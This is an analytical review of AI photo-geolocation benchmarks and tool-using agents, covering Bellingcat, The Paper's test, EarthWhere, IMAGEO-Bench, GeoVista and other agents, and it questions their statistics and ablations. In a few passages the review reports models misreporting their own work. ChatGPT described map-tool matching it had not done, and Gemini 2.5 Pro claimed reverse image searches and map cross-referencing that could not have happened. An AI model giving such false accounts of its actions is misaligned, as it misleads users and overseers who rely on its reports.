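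Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon performed best. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 photos within 1 km of the correct location, and the top performers placed more than half within 25 km. Postma and Ramalho conclude that models have become much better and can narrow down a location faster than a person under specific conditions. They add that no model came close to finding the exact spot every time, which matters most when someone uses the result to choose a military target.

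These shares are still rough estimates. For a model that placed exactly 10 of 52 photos within 1 km, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 11% to 32%. If two models each place about half the photos within 25 km, and their results are treated as independent samples, one would need to lead by roughly 10 photos to be clearly better. Comparing them photo by photo would probably lower that number, but small differences among the leading models are still weak evidence that one is better.

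Refusals affected scores less than on DoxBench. GeoSeer's fast version declined four photos, Mistral Large 4 declined one, Kimi K2.6 gave no coordinates for one, and Gemini 4 Argon repeatedly timed out on one. If a missing answer counts as zero, the four refusals limit GeoSeer's score to 92% of the maximum, and the time-outs lower Gemini's by at most 2 percentage points.

GeoCLIP is a useful comparison because it has no chain of thought, zoom or search. It turns a photo into numbers and picks the coordinates whose numerical description matches best. The leading language models beat it, but they also learned from far more data than GeoCLIP's few million photos, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of their lead comes from reasoning.

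The ranking of the language models can't either, because they differ in much besides how they reason. The improvement since 2025 is also hard to explain. Bellingcat changed the photos, the question and the scoring along with the models, so comparing scores across rounds can't show how large the gain was, let alone how much each cause contributed. A set of skills and tools that Bellingcat is developing for general-purpose AI agents may offer a better clue. In preliminary tests, these seemed to improve the agents' geolocation further, which suggests that even the current models aren't yet making full use of outside information.

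### Ten photos from a Chinese newsroom

In November 2026, journalists at the Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻) ran a smaller test, described in *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026). They took ten photos from colleagues' phones, one from each of ten countries, and removed the location data. They gave all six systems the same prompt, which asked for coordinates, and allowed one attempt per photo. The systems' settings differed, and the table shows them for four of the six.

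| System | Setting | Median error | Photos within 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, free version | GPT-6, high thinking | 0.39 km | 7 |
| Geo-Sleuth | GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 0.63 km | 7 |
| Gemini, free version | Gemini 3, automatic mode | 259 km | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Deep thinking with search | 420 km | 5 |

The large gap between ChatGPT's and Gemini's medians reflects a difference of only two photos. With ten photos, the median is the midpoint between the fifth- and sixth-best guesses. Gemini's fifth-best guess was within 25 km and its sixth was about 500 km off, which gives a median of about 259 km. If ChatGPT had missed two more photos by hundreds of kilometres, its median would have been similar.

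GeoSeer and Doubao, the Chinese company ByteDance's chatbot, had the highest and second-highest total scores, ahead of ChatGPT and Geo-Sleuth. Both were tested in their free, fast versions. They made fewer guesses within 1 km but were more consistent across the photos, and the journalists used the GeoGuessr formula, which gives little credit for precision at close range. The journalists acknowledge this, and that ten photos with a single run can't settle which system is best.

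They also compared ChatGPT's median with the 151 km of GeoGuessr's champion players. But those players guess from Street View scenes and can't search the web, while several of the AI systems looked things up, so the comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT is better at reading a landscape.

The systems used different methods. On a photo from the Chilean coast, ChatGPT noticed a pier and found a 2023 government decree on maritime concessions that mentioned a pier, a promenade and a boathouse at Bahía Porvenir. Gemini began with a lens-shaped cloud, which it read as a sign of strong, moist wind crossing coastal mountains. 澎湃新闻 considers search faster when a photo shows distinctive structures, and direct reading of the landscape better when it shows only hills, plants and coastline. If the first candidate is wrong, a search can easily keep turning up support for it.

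A model's later account of which tools it used is unreliable. Output from several of the systems described using map tools, but according to ChatGPT's output after the test, it had not actually matched the terrain in Google Earth. Measuring how much retrieval contributed therefore requires a log of the tool calls or a run with the tools switched off.

The journalists' difficulty ratings did not predict the results well either. The photo they rated easiest, of a Los Angeles street beside the Hall of Justice, came seventh in the systems' combined score, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. That mistake is hard to attribute to a lack of small details, since the photo included both the landmark and a legible bus-stop sign. A photo from Spain that they had rated moderately difficult came first, with all six guesses within 1 km and an average miss of about 140 m.

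## EarthWhere and IMAGEO-Bench: country-level and street-level accuracy

A model can often recognise a country from the general look of a place, but it usually needs a legible name or something else it can look up to find the right street. If so, long reasoning and web search should help more with streets than with countries. Two benchmarks from 2025 test this on far more photos than Bellingcat used. EarthWhere tests six models with and without web search, while IMAGEO-Bench tests reasoning and non-reasoning models on thousands of photos without tools.

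### The two parts of EarthWhere

*Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes EarthWhere, a set of 810 images in two parts. The country part has 500 street panoramas, and for each one the model picks from four countries, which are usually neighbours. Guessing would score 25%. Qian and colleagues started with 8,041 images from a dataset of people playing a geolocation game. They used two small AI models to filter out images with flags, distinctive lettering or number plates, then kept the 500 on which players had scored best.

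The street part has 310 frames from online videos in which someone works out a location step by step. The Chinese site Bilibili supplies 188, which mostly show China, and YouTube supplies 122, which mostly show Europe and America. The model must give coordinates for 143 frames and an address for the other 167. The model also gets any hint that the video relied on, such as the country. An address's score is the share of administrative levels it gets right before the first error, counting from the largest level down. If the hint is China and the task is to find the street, there are five levels, so an answer with the right province and city but the wrong county scores 0.4.

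EarthWhere also scores the written reasoning. Seven PhD students checked 861 cues against the videos, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether a model's reasoning used each one. Cues that narrow the location more count for more. Each cue's weight is its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over every order in which the cues could be added. Suppose an answer would score 0.6 with a street sign alone, 0.2 with road markings alone, and 1 with both. The sign adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its weight is 0.7, and the markings get 0.3.

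Gemini estimates these values itself, without running any model on the separate cues. The resulting score correlates only weakly with answer quality, from 0.12 to 0.39 across 16 settings. GPT-5 has the lowest correlation, probably because it shows only a summary of its reasoning.

In a more direct test, Qian and colleagues gave four models one to three of the verified cues in words, with search off. Scores generally rose with the number of cues. Because the cues describe only what is visible in the photo, the models had apparently missed some of them or given them too little weight, though the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

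### Search off and on

The table shows the percentage of photos each model placed correctly, first without search and then with it. The country figures are calculated from the number of photos in each part and the overall scores on UCSC-VLAA's project page, *Where on Earth?*. The OpenAI reasoning models ran at high effort. The distance columns cover the 96 YouTube and 47 Bilibili photos that required coordinates, minus a few missing responses.

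| Model | Right country | YouTube, within 1 km | YouTube, within 200 km | Bilibili, within 1 km | Bilibili, within 200 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4 → 64.5 | 58.1 → 65.6 | 86.0 → 85.4 | 2.1 → 6.4 | 53.2 → 55.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0 → 41.8 | 46.9 → 57.3 | 86.5 → 81.3 | 0.0 → 2.1 | 55.3 → 48.9 |
| o3 | 64.6 → 64.2 | 54.7 → 55.2 | 84.2 → 74.0 | 2.1 → 2.1 | 48.9 → 51.1 |
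| o4-mini | 46.4 → 50.9 | 27.1 → 52.7 | 68.8 → 71.0 | 2.1 → 2.3 | 44.7 → 44.2 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8 → 61.0 | 50.5 → 63.5 | 81.1 → 81.3 | 4.3 → 2.2 | 48.9 → 58.7 |
| GPT-4o | 61.6 → 48.5 | 46.3 → 47.4 | 82.1 → 81.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 52.2 → 55.3 |

Qian and colleagues report that search lowered country accuracy by 1.72 points on average. The average fell only because of GPT-4o, the only one of the six models that doesn't reason at length, which lost 13 points (about four standard errors). The other five gained 0.4 points on average. In one example, GPT-4o without search mentioned the trees and fencing beside a country road and correctly chose Chile. With search, it chose Argentina and didn't mention the fencing.

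Comparing the country part with the street part is a poor test of how geographic scale affects accuracy, because the photos are different, the country part is multiple choice, and its filters removed most of the lettering that a model could have searched for. With that lettering, search might have helped with countries too.

Comparing accuracy at different distances on the same photos is a better test. Averaged over the six models, search raised the share of YouTube photos placed within 1 km by 9.7 points. It raised the share within 5 km by 3.0 points and within 20 km by 1.4, but lowered the share within 200 km by 2.5. On balance, search mostly refined guesses that were already within a few kilometres.

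However, these frames come from public videos that reveal the location, so a search could have found the source video. Finding it would also have corrected distant guesses and raised accuracy at 200 km. That accuracy fell, so leaked answers probably don't explain most of the gain.

o4-mini gained the most, going from 26 photos within 1 km to 49, which brought it almost level with o3. It is a smaller model and probably knows less about individual places, so looking things up may have made up for missing world knowledge. o3 gained one photo at 1 km but lost nine at 200 km. The small gain fits Patterson's finding that o3 guessed about as well without search, though he saw no such loss.

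The Bilibili photos don't show the same pattern. No model placed more than three of the 47 within 1 km, with or without search, and accuracy at 200 km rose by an average of 1.7 points. Qian and colleagues attribute the gap between the two sources to regional bias in the models, but the Bilibili puzzles may also be harder.

### More effort, with and without search

EarthWhere tests three OpenAI models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, but does not test the same models with reasoning fully off. On the country-level part, going from medium to high effort raised o3's accuracy by 1.3 points and left o4-mini's unchanged with search on. It lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 2.5 points without search and 1.5 points with it. With 500 photos, all of these changes could be due to chance.

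The next table gives the address scores as percentages, again without search and then with it.

| Model and source | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, Bilibili | 25.7 → 23.5 | 26.2 → 26.8 | 23.9 → 22.0 |
| o4-mini, Bilibili | 19.7 → 15.2 | 17.5 → 19.8 | 16.5 → 20.8 |
| GPT-5, Bilibili | 26.1 → 25.4 | 23.3 → 26.5 | 23.6 → 28.1 |
| o3, YouTube | 84.3 → 77.2 | 73.9 → 79.7 | 79.7 → 90.1 |
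| o4-mini, YouTube | 62.7 → 63.6 | 65.4 → 72.9 | 61.2 → 67.4 |
| GPT-5, YouTube | 76.9 → 81.9 | 83.1 → 69.9 | 78.9 → 75.6 |

Among the other models, search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's address score from 26.1 to 26.8 on Bilibili and from 79.6 to 84.7 on YouTube. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 15.3 to 20.1 on Bilibili and from 61.6 to 72.4 on YouTube. GPT-4o's score fell with search, from 23.2 to 19.2 on Bilibili and from 71.9 to 71.0 on YouTube.

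Search seems to help more at high reasoning effort than at low effort. On Bilibili, search lowered the three OpenAI models' average score from 23.8 to 21.4 at low effort, but raised it from 21.3 to 23.6 at high effort. The YouTube averages moved in the same direction. This is weak evidence, because the difference between the two effects on Bilibili is 4.8 points with a standard error of roughly 3, and the YouTube averages cover only 26 photos. If the pattern is real, it may be because a model that thinks longer writes better queries or rejects more misleading results.

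Qian and colleagues conclude that medium effort beats low effort when search is on, and that high effort adds nothing more. For YouTube, this depends on one doubtful number, GPT-5's score at medium effort with search. The main text gives 83.1, but the full results in the appendix give 69.9 and list 83.1 for the run without search. If the appendix is right, the average is 74.2 at both low and medium effort, and only high effort improves on it.

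EarthWhere also tested GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, alongside OpenAI's reasoning models GPT-5 and o3. Without search, GPT-4o named the right country for 61.6% of the panoramas, compared with 60.8% for GPT-5 and 64.6% for o3. It placed 44 of 95 YouTube photos within 1 km of their true location, compared with 48 for GPT-5 and 52 for o3. The gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models is somewhat wider at street level, as expected if reasoning matters more there, but all of these differences could be due to chance.

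### A 1950s beach photo, from cue to coordinates

One EarthWhere photo shows a person in a deckchair on a crowded beach. The hint dates it to the mid-1950s and places it in "Northern Europe or south of the UK". Gemini 2.5 Pro, with search on, reached its answer in these steps:

| Step | What the output contains | What the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | Deckchairs, wide sand, a long seawall with a simple railing, faint buildings | Fine perception, especially for the railing and buildings |
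| Candidates | The seawall looks Belgian or Dutch, so five resorts in those countries | Deliberation, using world knowledge |
| Queries | Searches such as "Ostend beach 1950s" and "Scheveningen pier 1950s" | Retrieval |
| Comparison | The railing resembles the one in old photos of Ostend | Fine perception and deliberation |
| Coordinates | The sand in front of Ostend's casino, because it is a central, popular spot | Deliberation, with little evidence |

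The photo was taken at Littlehampton, on the south coast of England, about 250 km from Ostend. Qian and colleagues classify the failure as incomplete searching and blame weak queries and too few rounds of search. But the model made the decisive mistake before its first query, when it ruled out southern England because of the seawall. It then searched only for Belgian and Dutch resorts, and more searches of that kind would only have produced more pictures of Ostend. The output also includes a claim that reverse image searches confirmed Ostend, which can't be true of a photo from Littlehampton.

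More reasoning doesn't always prevent this kind of mistake. In another EarthWhere case, GLM-4.5V, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, considered the correct city, Dalian, for an aerial photo, but rejected it because the coastline seemed different and settled on Xiamen.

### IMAGEO-Bench: reasoning models without tools

*From Pixels to Places* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on three sets of photos. The global set contains 6,152 street images from 396 cities. The American set contains 2,929 photos by Google Maps users of places such as restaurants, hotels and parks, many taken indoors. The private set contains 220 of the researchers' own photos, which had never been online.

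No model had tools. The prompt required each one to describe landmarks, text, cultural indicators and the surroundings before giving an address and coordinates. The "non-reasoning" models therefore reasoned briefly as well, which probably reduced the advantage of the reasoning models. Within OpenAI's family, the results were:

| Photos | Model | Right city | Right country or state | Median error | Cost per photo |
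|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | GPT-4.1 | 39.6% | 88.9% (country) | 10.5 km | $0.0054 |
| Global | o3 | 42.0% | 88.7% (country) | 8.2 km | $0.0146 |
| American | GPT-4.1 | 20.7% | 44.2% (state) | 236 km | $0.0046 |
| American | o3 | 23.9% | 45.8% (state) | 214 km | $0.0115 |
| Private | GPT-4.1 | 60.0% | 97.7% (country) | 1.4 km | $0.0048 |
| Private | o3 | 60.8% | 96.9% (country) | 0.9 km | $0.0112 |

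o3's lead in city accuracy is nearly three standard errors on each of the two large sets, so it is unlikely to be chance. On DoxBench, with far fewer photos, o3's similarly small lead could have been. At country level, o3 has no lead at all, and with 6,152 photos a true advantage of more than about one point is unlikely. This is the pattern we would expect if reasoning helps with cities more than with countries. But o3 may also just know more about individual cities. It also cost between 2.3 and 2.7 times as much per photo.

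Google's models are harder to compare. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons, named the right city for 44.1% of the global photos and the right country for 92.4%. The older, non-reasoning Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 38.1% and 82.6%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher median error (4.2 km against 3.5 km), probably because Gemini 1.5 Pro left some of the harder photos unanswered. Gemini 1.5 Pro also cost less than half as much per photo ($0.0024 against $0.0056), though the low token count for Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that its listed cost leaves out hidden thinking.

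Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested a similar pair of Alibaba models on 300 Street View panoramas. The reasoning model QvQ-Max placed 84 within 1 km and 200 within 25 km, while Qwen-VL-Max placed 79 and 193. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and the gain is no larger at 1 km than at 25 km.

In *ERGeoBench* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was slightly better than GPT-4o at locating single views (65.6 against 62.0), despite scoring lower on basic perception (68.4 against 82.8). Its lead disappeared with full panoramas (66.7 against 67.1). Reasoning may help more when a photo contains few cues, but o1 scored higher on a test of common-sense knowledge, which may also explain its lead on single views.

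### Which cues go with small errors

Li and colleagues used regression to relate each model's errors to its own description of the photo, including whether the scene was urban and whether it contained a landmark. Nearly all the models did better on urban, outdoor and street-level scenes, and on photos with landmarks. For o3, these descriptions explained 14% of the variation in log distance error on the global photos, 18% on the American ones and 27% on the private ones. The rest must come from something else, such as the wording of a particular sign.

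The models generated these descriptions themselves, which limits what the regression can show. Claude 3.5 Haiku reported a landmark in 99.67% of photos, compared with 41.77% for the others, so its landmark label provides almost no information about the photo.

o3 named the right city for 46.6% of the global photos with visible text and 24.0% of those without, with median errors of 3.7 km and 187 km respectively. An error of 187 km often still lands in the right country, which fits the idea that models need text mainly at finer scales. Li and colleagues call this a text-masking ablation, but they describe comparing images that contain text with images that don't. o3's overall accuracy of 42.0% is also consistent with that comparison if about 80% of the photos had text. If the two groups are different photos, those without text may also be more rural and harder for other reasons.

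On the American photos, the gap was much smaller (26.1% with text and 18.9% without). Li and colleagues point out that much of the text in these photos is generic, such as the name of a chain store, so reading it isn't enough to identify a street.

Zhang and Cheng found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was smallest when its reasoning mentioned stations, bus stops or airports, followed by language and text. Building style appeared in 97% of its explanations, so mentions of it are nearly useless for telling good guesses from bad ones.

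A model can sometimes locate a photo from a name it reads without looking the name up. In one IMAGEO-Bench photo, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the words "BERGA FASĀDES" on a gable, recognised them as Latvian and identified the street as Tirgoņu iela in Riga. Its guess was about 170 m off. The output mentions cross-referencing maps, but the model had no map tool, so the location probably came from its training.

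### The same question with newer models

These scores describe models from 2025 or earlier. Nobody appears to have published a full rerun of either benchmark on 2026 models. *Thinking with Map* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, as it compares models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on photos from IMAGEO-Bench. Its most useful result on accuracy at different distances comes from its own test set of Chinese street scenes. Ji, Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-30B, a general-purpose open model, a zoom tool and several map tools without training it to use them. The table shows the percentage of photos placed within each distance, without tools and then with them.

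| Distance | 599 easy photos | 1,901 hard photos |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 4.0 → 33.1 | 0.2 → 10.8 |
| 2 km | 21.9 → 40.3 | 1.9 → 12.1 |
| 10 km | 68.6 → 53.7 | 10.4 → 16.1 |
| 25 km | 72.0 → 56.9 | 14.2 → 19.1 |
| 200 km | 75.6 → 59.9 | 28.6 → 25.6 |
| 750 km | 83.3 → 64.7 | 52.8 → 38.3 |

With tools, the model found the exact place far more often, but it was much more likely to guess the wrong part of China. These changes are in the same direction as on EarthWhere's YouTube photos, but much larger. The gain at 500 m may be unusually large because every photo shows the surroundings of a business or other named place listed by AMAP, a Chinese map service, and the map tools can search those listings. The losses at long range are avoidable. After the model was trained to use the tools, its long-range accuracy on both sets rose above what it had been without them.

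Extra steps can also help more at coarse scales than at fine ones. *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026) gives Gemini 3.0 Flash a procedure for proposing and checking candidate places. On one test set, this raised the share of photos placed within 500 m of their true location from 14.9% to 16.9%, and the share within 750 km from 78.8% to 85.9%. With the older GPT-4o-mini, the gains were 0.1 and 9.4 percentage points. Checking alternatives may prevent the kind of early mistake that led Gemini 2.5 Pro to Ostend. Models therefore do not always recognise a country at once, and even with four options to choose from in EarthWhere, the best model was wrong on nearly a third of the photos.

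## GeoVista and other agents trained to zoom and search

When researchers gave general-purpose models search or map tools without further training, the models often located more photos precisely but made more large errors. Several groups have since trained open models to use tools while locating photos. These groups control their agents' training and tools (agents are models that work in steps and call tools), so they can remove one part and measure the effect, whereas outsiders testing o3 can do little more than switch off search.

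In November 2025, Wang, Liu and colleagues released an agent trained to zoom and search, which they describe in *GeoVista*. They wanted an open model that could do both in its chain of thought, much as o3 does.

### A bus stop in Berlin

GeoVista is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters, and works in a loop. The model writes a thought and a tool call, and a program runs the call and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the whole conversation and writes its next thought. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or reaches a turn limit, which was six in training. The zoom tool takes the corners of a rectangle and returns an enlarged crop. The search tool takes a query and returns up to ten web results as text.

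Suppose GeoVista receives a panorama, 4,096 pixels wide, of a Berlin street with a bus stop. The system shrinks each image to at most 2 million pixels, so this one reaches the model about 2,000 pixels wide. The model can read German on the shop signs but can't read the sign at the stop. It crops the image to that sign, which restores the lost pixels, and reads "Schöneberger Straße". GeoVista's tools allow all of these hypothetical steps.

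Schöneberg is a district of Berlin, so the model can now guess Berlin from what it learned in training. Hamburg also has a Schöneberger Straße, so the model searches for the street name together with the bus line's number, and the results show which city's buses stop there.

In this example, the model needed neither tool to name the country. It needed zoom to read the street name, but it might have chosen Berlin without the search. Finding the right street within the city would probably depend on both tools, so the measured benefit of each tool depends on how close a guess must be to count as correct.

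### Training on examples and on rewards

Wang and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning alone, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the better attempts more likely. The resulting model gave very short answers and tended not to call tools. They therefore added a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, with about 2,000 worked examples for GeoVista to imitate. Seed-1.6-Vision, a ByteDance model, proposed areas to enlarge and search queries, and wrote the accompanying reasoning. Wang and colleagues kept examples with wrong answers because they wanted to teach the pattern of tool use.

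The reinforcement learning stage used about 12,000 images. An attempt earned 4 points for the right city, 2 for only the right state or province, 1 for only the right country and 0 otherwise. The training method compares the attempts at each image with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four attempts to locate a photo from Los Angeles give the answers Los Angeles, San Francisco, Chicago and Paris. They earn 4, 2, 1 and 0 points, so their advantages are about +1.5, +0.2, −0.5 and −1.2. Training makes the attempts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If only the right city earned points, San Francisco would score the same as Paris.

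The reward doesn't depend on whether a crop or search was useful. Every step in a successful attempt gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces useless crops that came before a right answer. A trained agent may therefore zoom often even if zooming rarely helps.

### GeoVista without parts of its training

Wang and colleagues tested GeoVista on GeoBench, their set of 1,142 photos, panoramas and satellite images, from which they had removed famous landmarks and scenes with too few cues. GeoVista named the right country for 92.6%, the right state or province for 79.6% and the right city for 72.7%. The original Qwen model scored 58.9%, 42.9% and 32.6%. The ablations cover only the median error and city-level accuracy:

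| Version | Median error | Right city, panoramas | Right city, photos | Right city, satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 2,210 km | 24.2% | 44.7% | 16.1% |
| No supervised stage | 55.3 km | 48.5% | 43.6% | 27.5% |
| No reinforcement learning | 11.2 km | 54.9% | 57.2% | 29.7% |
| Reward for the right city only | 4.1 km | 75.0% | 69.0% | 40.7% |
| Full GeoVista | 2.4 km | 79.5% | 72.3% | 44.9% |

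Wang and colleagues credit tool calls, "especially the web-search tool", for much of GeoVista's performance. The ablations don't test this, because none of them removes zoom, search or both.

Some of the gain seems to have had little to do with tools. The version trained only with reinforcement learning, with no supervised stage, tended not to call them, yet its accuracy on panoramas doubled. It may have learned what the cities in its training data look like, since its training and test images came from the same kinds of source. It may also have learned to give answers in the expected form.

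On panoramas, the supervised stage alone adds 30.7 points and reinforcement learning alone adds 24.3. Together they add 55.3, almost exactly the sum of the two. On ordinary photos, the supervised stage alone adds 12.5 points and reinforcement learning alone loses 1.1, but together they add 27.5. Reinforcement learning helped with photos only after supervised training on worked examples. Those examples taught the model both to use tools and to write out its reasoning, and either may have made the difference.

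GeoVista also did much worse when Ji and colleagues asked it for coordinates instead of a place name. On GeoBench it placed only 58.4% of images within 750 km of the correct location, although in the original test it had named the right country for 92.6%. They note that GeoVista's training didn't prepare it to answer in coordinates. Wang and colleagues had passed its answers through a geocoding service, which converts an address into coordinates, before measuring distances.

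### Zooming adds no new evidence

Zooming can only reveal detail that the photo file already contains. A search or map lookup can add information that is in neither the photo nor the model, such as a bus route. In Street View, moving down the road also provides new evidence, because the next panorama is a different image.

*Learning to Wander* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) introduced WanderBench to test this kind of exploration. It has 1,047 locations with about 31 connected panoramas each, and a model can turn within a panorama or move to another. From any starting point, the model can go at least ten steps without reaching the edge.

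The panoramas are 2,048 pixels wide and cover 360 degrees, or about 5.7 pixels per degree. A letter 20 cm high on a sign 40 m away is therefore less than 2 pixels high, and cropping can't make it legible. From 10 m away, the same letter is about 6.5 pixels high, which may be enough to read it. Turning adds information only if the model doesn't already have the whole panorama.

Zheng and colleagues report that GeoAoT, their method of choosing actions, improves fine-grained accuracy. An agent that moves also takes more reasoning steps, so the gain could come from the movement or from the extra reasoning. To separate the two, a control could give the agent the same number of steps but return the starting panorama each time.

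With a single panorama and no movement, o3 scored 52.4% at street level and GPT-4o 40.3%. Their scores were nearly equal at city level (73.4% and 73.0%) and country level (92.2% and 91.9%). This fits the idea that long reasoning helps mainly at street level, although the two models also differ in training. Both models also helped choose the locations, so the set may favour places they could already recognise.

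### Three agents with tools removed or added

In *SpotAgent*, Jia, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model as GeoVista to use zoom, web search and geocoding. They first taught it the coordinates of about 200,000 photos, then trained it on about 6,000 worked examples of tool use. The final stage was reinforcement learning without tools.

In *REVERSE*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) started from the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B and trained it on the coordinates of about 4 million photos. Their agent can zoom, search the web with text, or select part of a photo for a reverse image search. Reinforcement learning rewarded the agent for useful searches as well as accurate guesses.

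Ji and colleagues tested the agent Thinking with Map on 2,500 Chinese street scenes. They also tried each type of tool separately on Qwen3-VL-30B before any training in tool use.

The table shows the changes in percentage points. The closest threshold is 1 km for SpotAgent and REVERSE, and 500 m for Thinking with Map.

| Agent | Tools available | Change | Closest threshold | 25 km | 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
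| SpotAgent | Zoom, web search, geocoding | Zoom removed | −0.5 | −1.9 | −4.3 |
| | | Search removed | −0.4 | −2.3 | −6.4 |
| | | Geocoding removed | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1.6 |
| Thinking with Map, before training | None at first | Zoom added | +0.4 | −1.5 | −6.5 |
| | | Web search added | +0.7 | +1.3 | −10.3 |
| | | Map tools added | +15.0 | +0.1 | −15.5 |
| REVERSE | Zoom, image search, text search | Zoom removed | −0.5 | −1.3 | −1.5 |
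| | | Image search removed | −10.5 | −10.3 | −5.5 |

SpotAgent's results come from Im2GPS3k, a set of about 3,000 Flickr photos. If the runs were independent samples, chance could explain all of SpotAgent's changes at 1 km and 25 km. Switching search providers alone changed its score at 25 km by 0.8 points. Its larger losses at 750 km are unlikely to be due to chance.

In Thinking with Map, zoom alone raised the number of photos placed within 500 m only from 28 to 37. The number rose to 44 with web search and to 404 with map tools. The map result matches the score of the full system before training, which also includes zoom, so the model may have needed zoom to read some of the names it looked up. Ji and colleagues report no run with maps but without zoom.

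The REVERSE results are less precise than they look. The full agent's scores come from 2,997 photos. But the scores with tools removed are all whole numbers, and nearly all are even, as they would be if Li, Jia and colleagues had used only 50 or 100 photos. With 50 photos, the score at 25 km would have a standard error of about 7 points. The loss of 10 points without image search is therefore only weak evidence that image search helps, and the loss of 1.3 points without zoom is almost no evidence about whether zoom does.

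In REVERSE, the untrained model zoomed an average of 1.53 times per photo, and the fully trained agent only 0.07 times. Zooming therefore can't have directly improved more than 7% of the trained agent's guesses. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that zoom was useless, because training rewarded searches but not useful crops, and the prompt included an instruction not to zoom before an image search. The agent also continued to select parts of photos as input for its image search.

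### When an agent depends on its tools

Removing a tool from an agent that has learned to use it can make the tool seem more valuable than it is. The agent loses the information the tool provided, and it also has to work in a situation its training didn't cover. It might call the missing tool, stop without an answer or follow instructions that no longer make sense.

*LocationAgent* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a Reasoner that decides what to investigate, an Executor that runs the tools and a Recorder that keeps track of the evidence. The agent uses ready-made models, so its dependence on tools comes from its instructions rather than from training. On 300 photos of places in China, removing image search lowered the share with the correct city from 84.7% to 49.7%. But Seed-1.6-Vision, the agent's usual reasoning model, scored 58.0% by itself. The whole framework therefore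 added only 26.7 points, less than the apparent value of image search alone.

The agent scored below the plain model because its instructions forbid guesses that retrieved evidence doesn't support, so without image search it couldn't fall back on its own knowledge. Li, Xiao and colleagues also found that it wrote vague text queries, such as one for cities with very tall skyscrapers.

The benefit at street level is much larger. The plain model placed 2.0% of photos within 1 km, and the full agent placed 54.3%. The agent placed 21.3% without image search and 36.3% without text search. A loss of instructions or format is unlikely to explain most of a gain that large. However, the photos came from an online game in which players upload images for others to locate. Image search may have found copies of some of them, which could account for part of the gain.

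The main results also include three city scores that can't all be correct: the agent named the right city for 84.7% of photos, its coordinates were in the right city for 100%, and the city it named always matched its coordinates.

SpotAgent's losses may have a similar cause. The loss from removing zoom grows with distance, but if zoom mainly helped SpotAgent read street signs, the loss should be largest at 1 km and almost zero at 2,500 km. If SpotAgent without zoom failed to return a usable answer for 6.4% of photos, regardless of how hard they were, each score would fall by 6.4% of its original value.

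| | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual loss without zoom | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Loss if 6.4% of runs failed | 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

I chose 6.4% to match the last column, but the other columns fit well too.

Jia and colleagues don't report how often the agent failed without zoom, so this is only a possible explanation. The losses without search follow nearly the same pattern. Such failures do occur. Even with all its tools, REVERSE gave no usable coordinates for 9.5% of photos after its supervised training in tool use.

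The value of zoom in SpotAgent also depends on search. Adding zoom lowers the share of photos placed within 2,500 km by 2.5 percentage points when SpotAgent has geocoding but no search, and raises it by 5.5 points when it has both. Zoom may help it write better search queries, but SpotAgent may also work best with the full set of tools in its worked examples.

A fairer test would train two agents on the same photos, one with zoom and one without, and compare their results. None of these groups reports such a test. The closest comparison comes from REVERSE. After training on 4 million photos, and before it learned to use tools, its model gave coordinates directly, with no chain of thought:

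| Version of the REVERSE model | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no tools | 8.5% | 32.3% | 47.8% | 62.6% |
| Trained on coordinates, no tools | 18.1% | 42.5% | 57.6% | 74.8% |
| Full agent | 22.5% | 48.3% | 59.3% | 73.5% |

The full agent scores 16 points higher than the untrained model at 25 km, but only 5.8 points higher than the model trained on coordinates. At 750 km, it scores 1.3 points lower than the coordinate-trained model. Even the 5.8-point gain combines the effects of reasoning, three tools and further training. Li, Jia and colleagues also present a "no tool" score as an ablation of the full agent, but it is identical to the untrained model's score at every distance, so using it as the baseline would attribute to the tools everything the model learned in training.

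Much of the gain from training on coordinates, when measured at 25 km, may also come from answering more often rather than from world knowledge. The untrained model gave usable coordinates for only 71.3% of photos and placed about 45% of those within 25 km. The trained model answered every photo and placed 42.5% within 25 km. The trained model placed 18.1% of photos within 1 km, compared with 12% of the photos the untrained model answered, so it probably did learn more about specific places.

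Testing an agent without a tool can also understate the tool's value if the agent keeps what the tool helped it learn during training. This may have happened in Ma and colleagues' zoom experiment.

### Deliberation with the same tools

Li, Xiao and colleagues also ran LocationAgent with different models as its Reasoner, and accuracy varied even though the framework and tools stayed the same. Seed-1.6-Vision named the right city most often, ahead of Grok 4, and larger models generally beat smaller ones such as GPT-5 mini.

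This is only weak evidence that deliberation helps. A larger model may plan its searches better, but it may also know more places or interpret the photo more accurately. The framework's design may also favour Seed, since several of the framework's developers work at ByteDance, which makes Seed. Varying one model's reasoning effort, as Qian and colleagues did, would be a better test.

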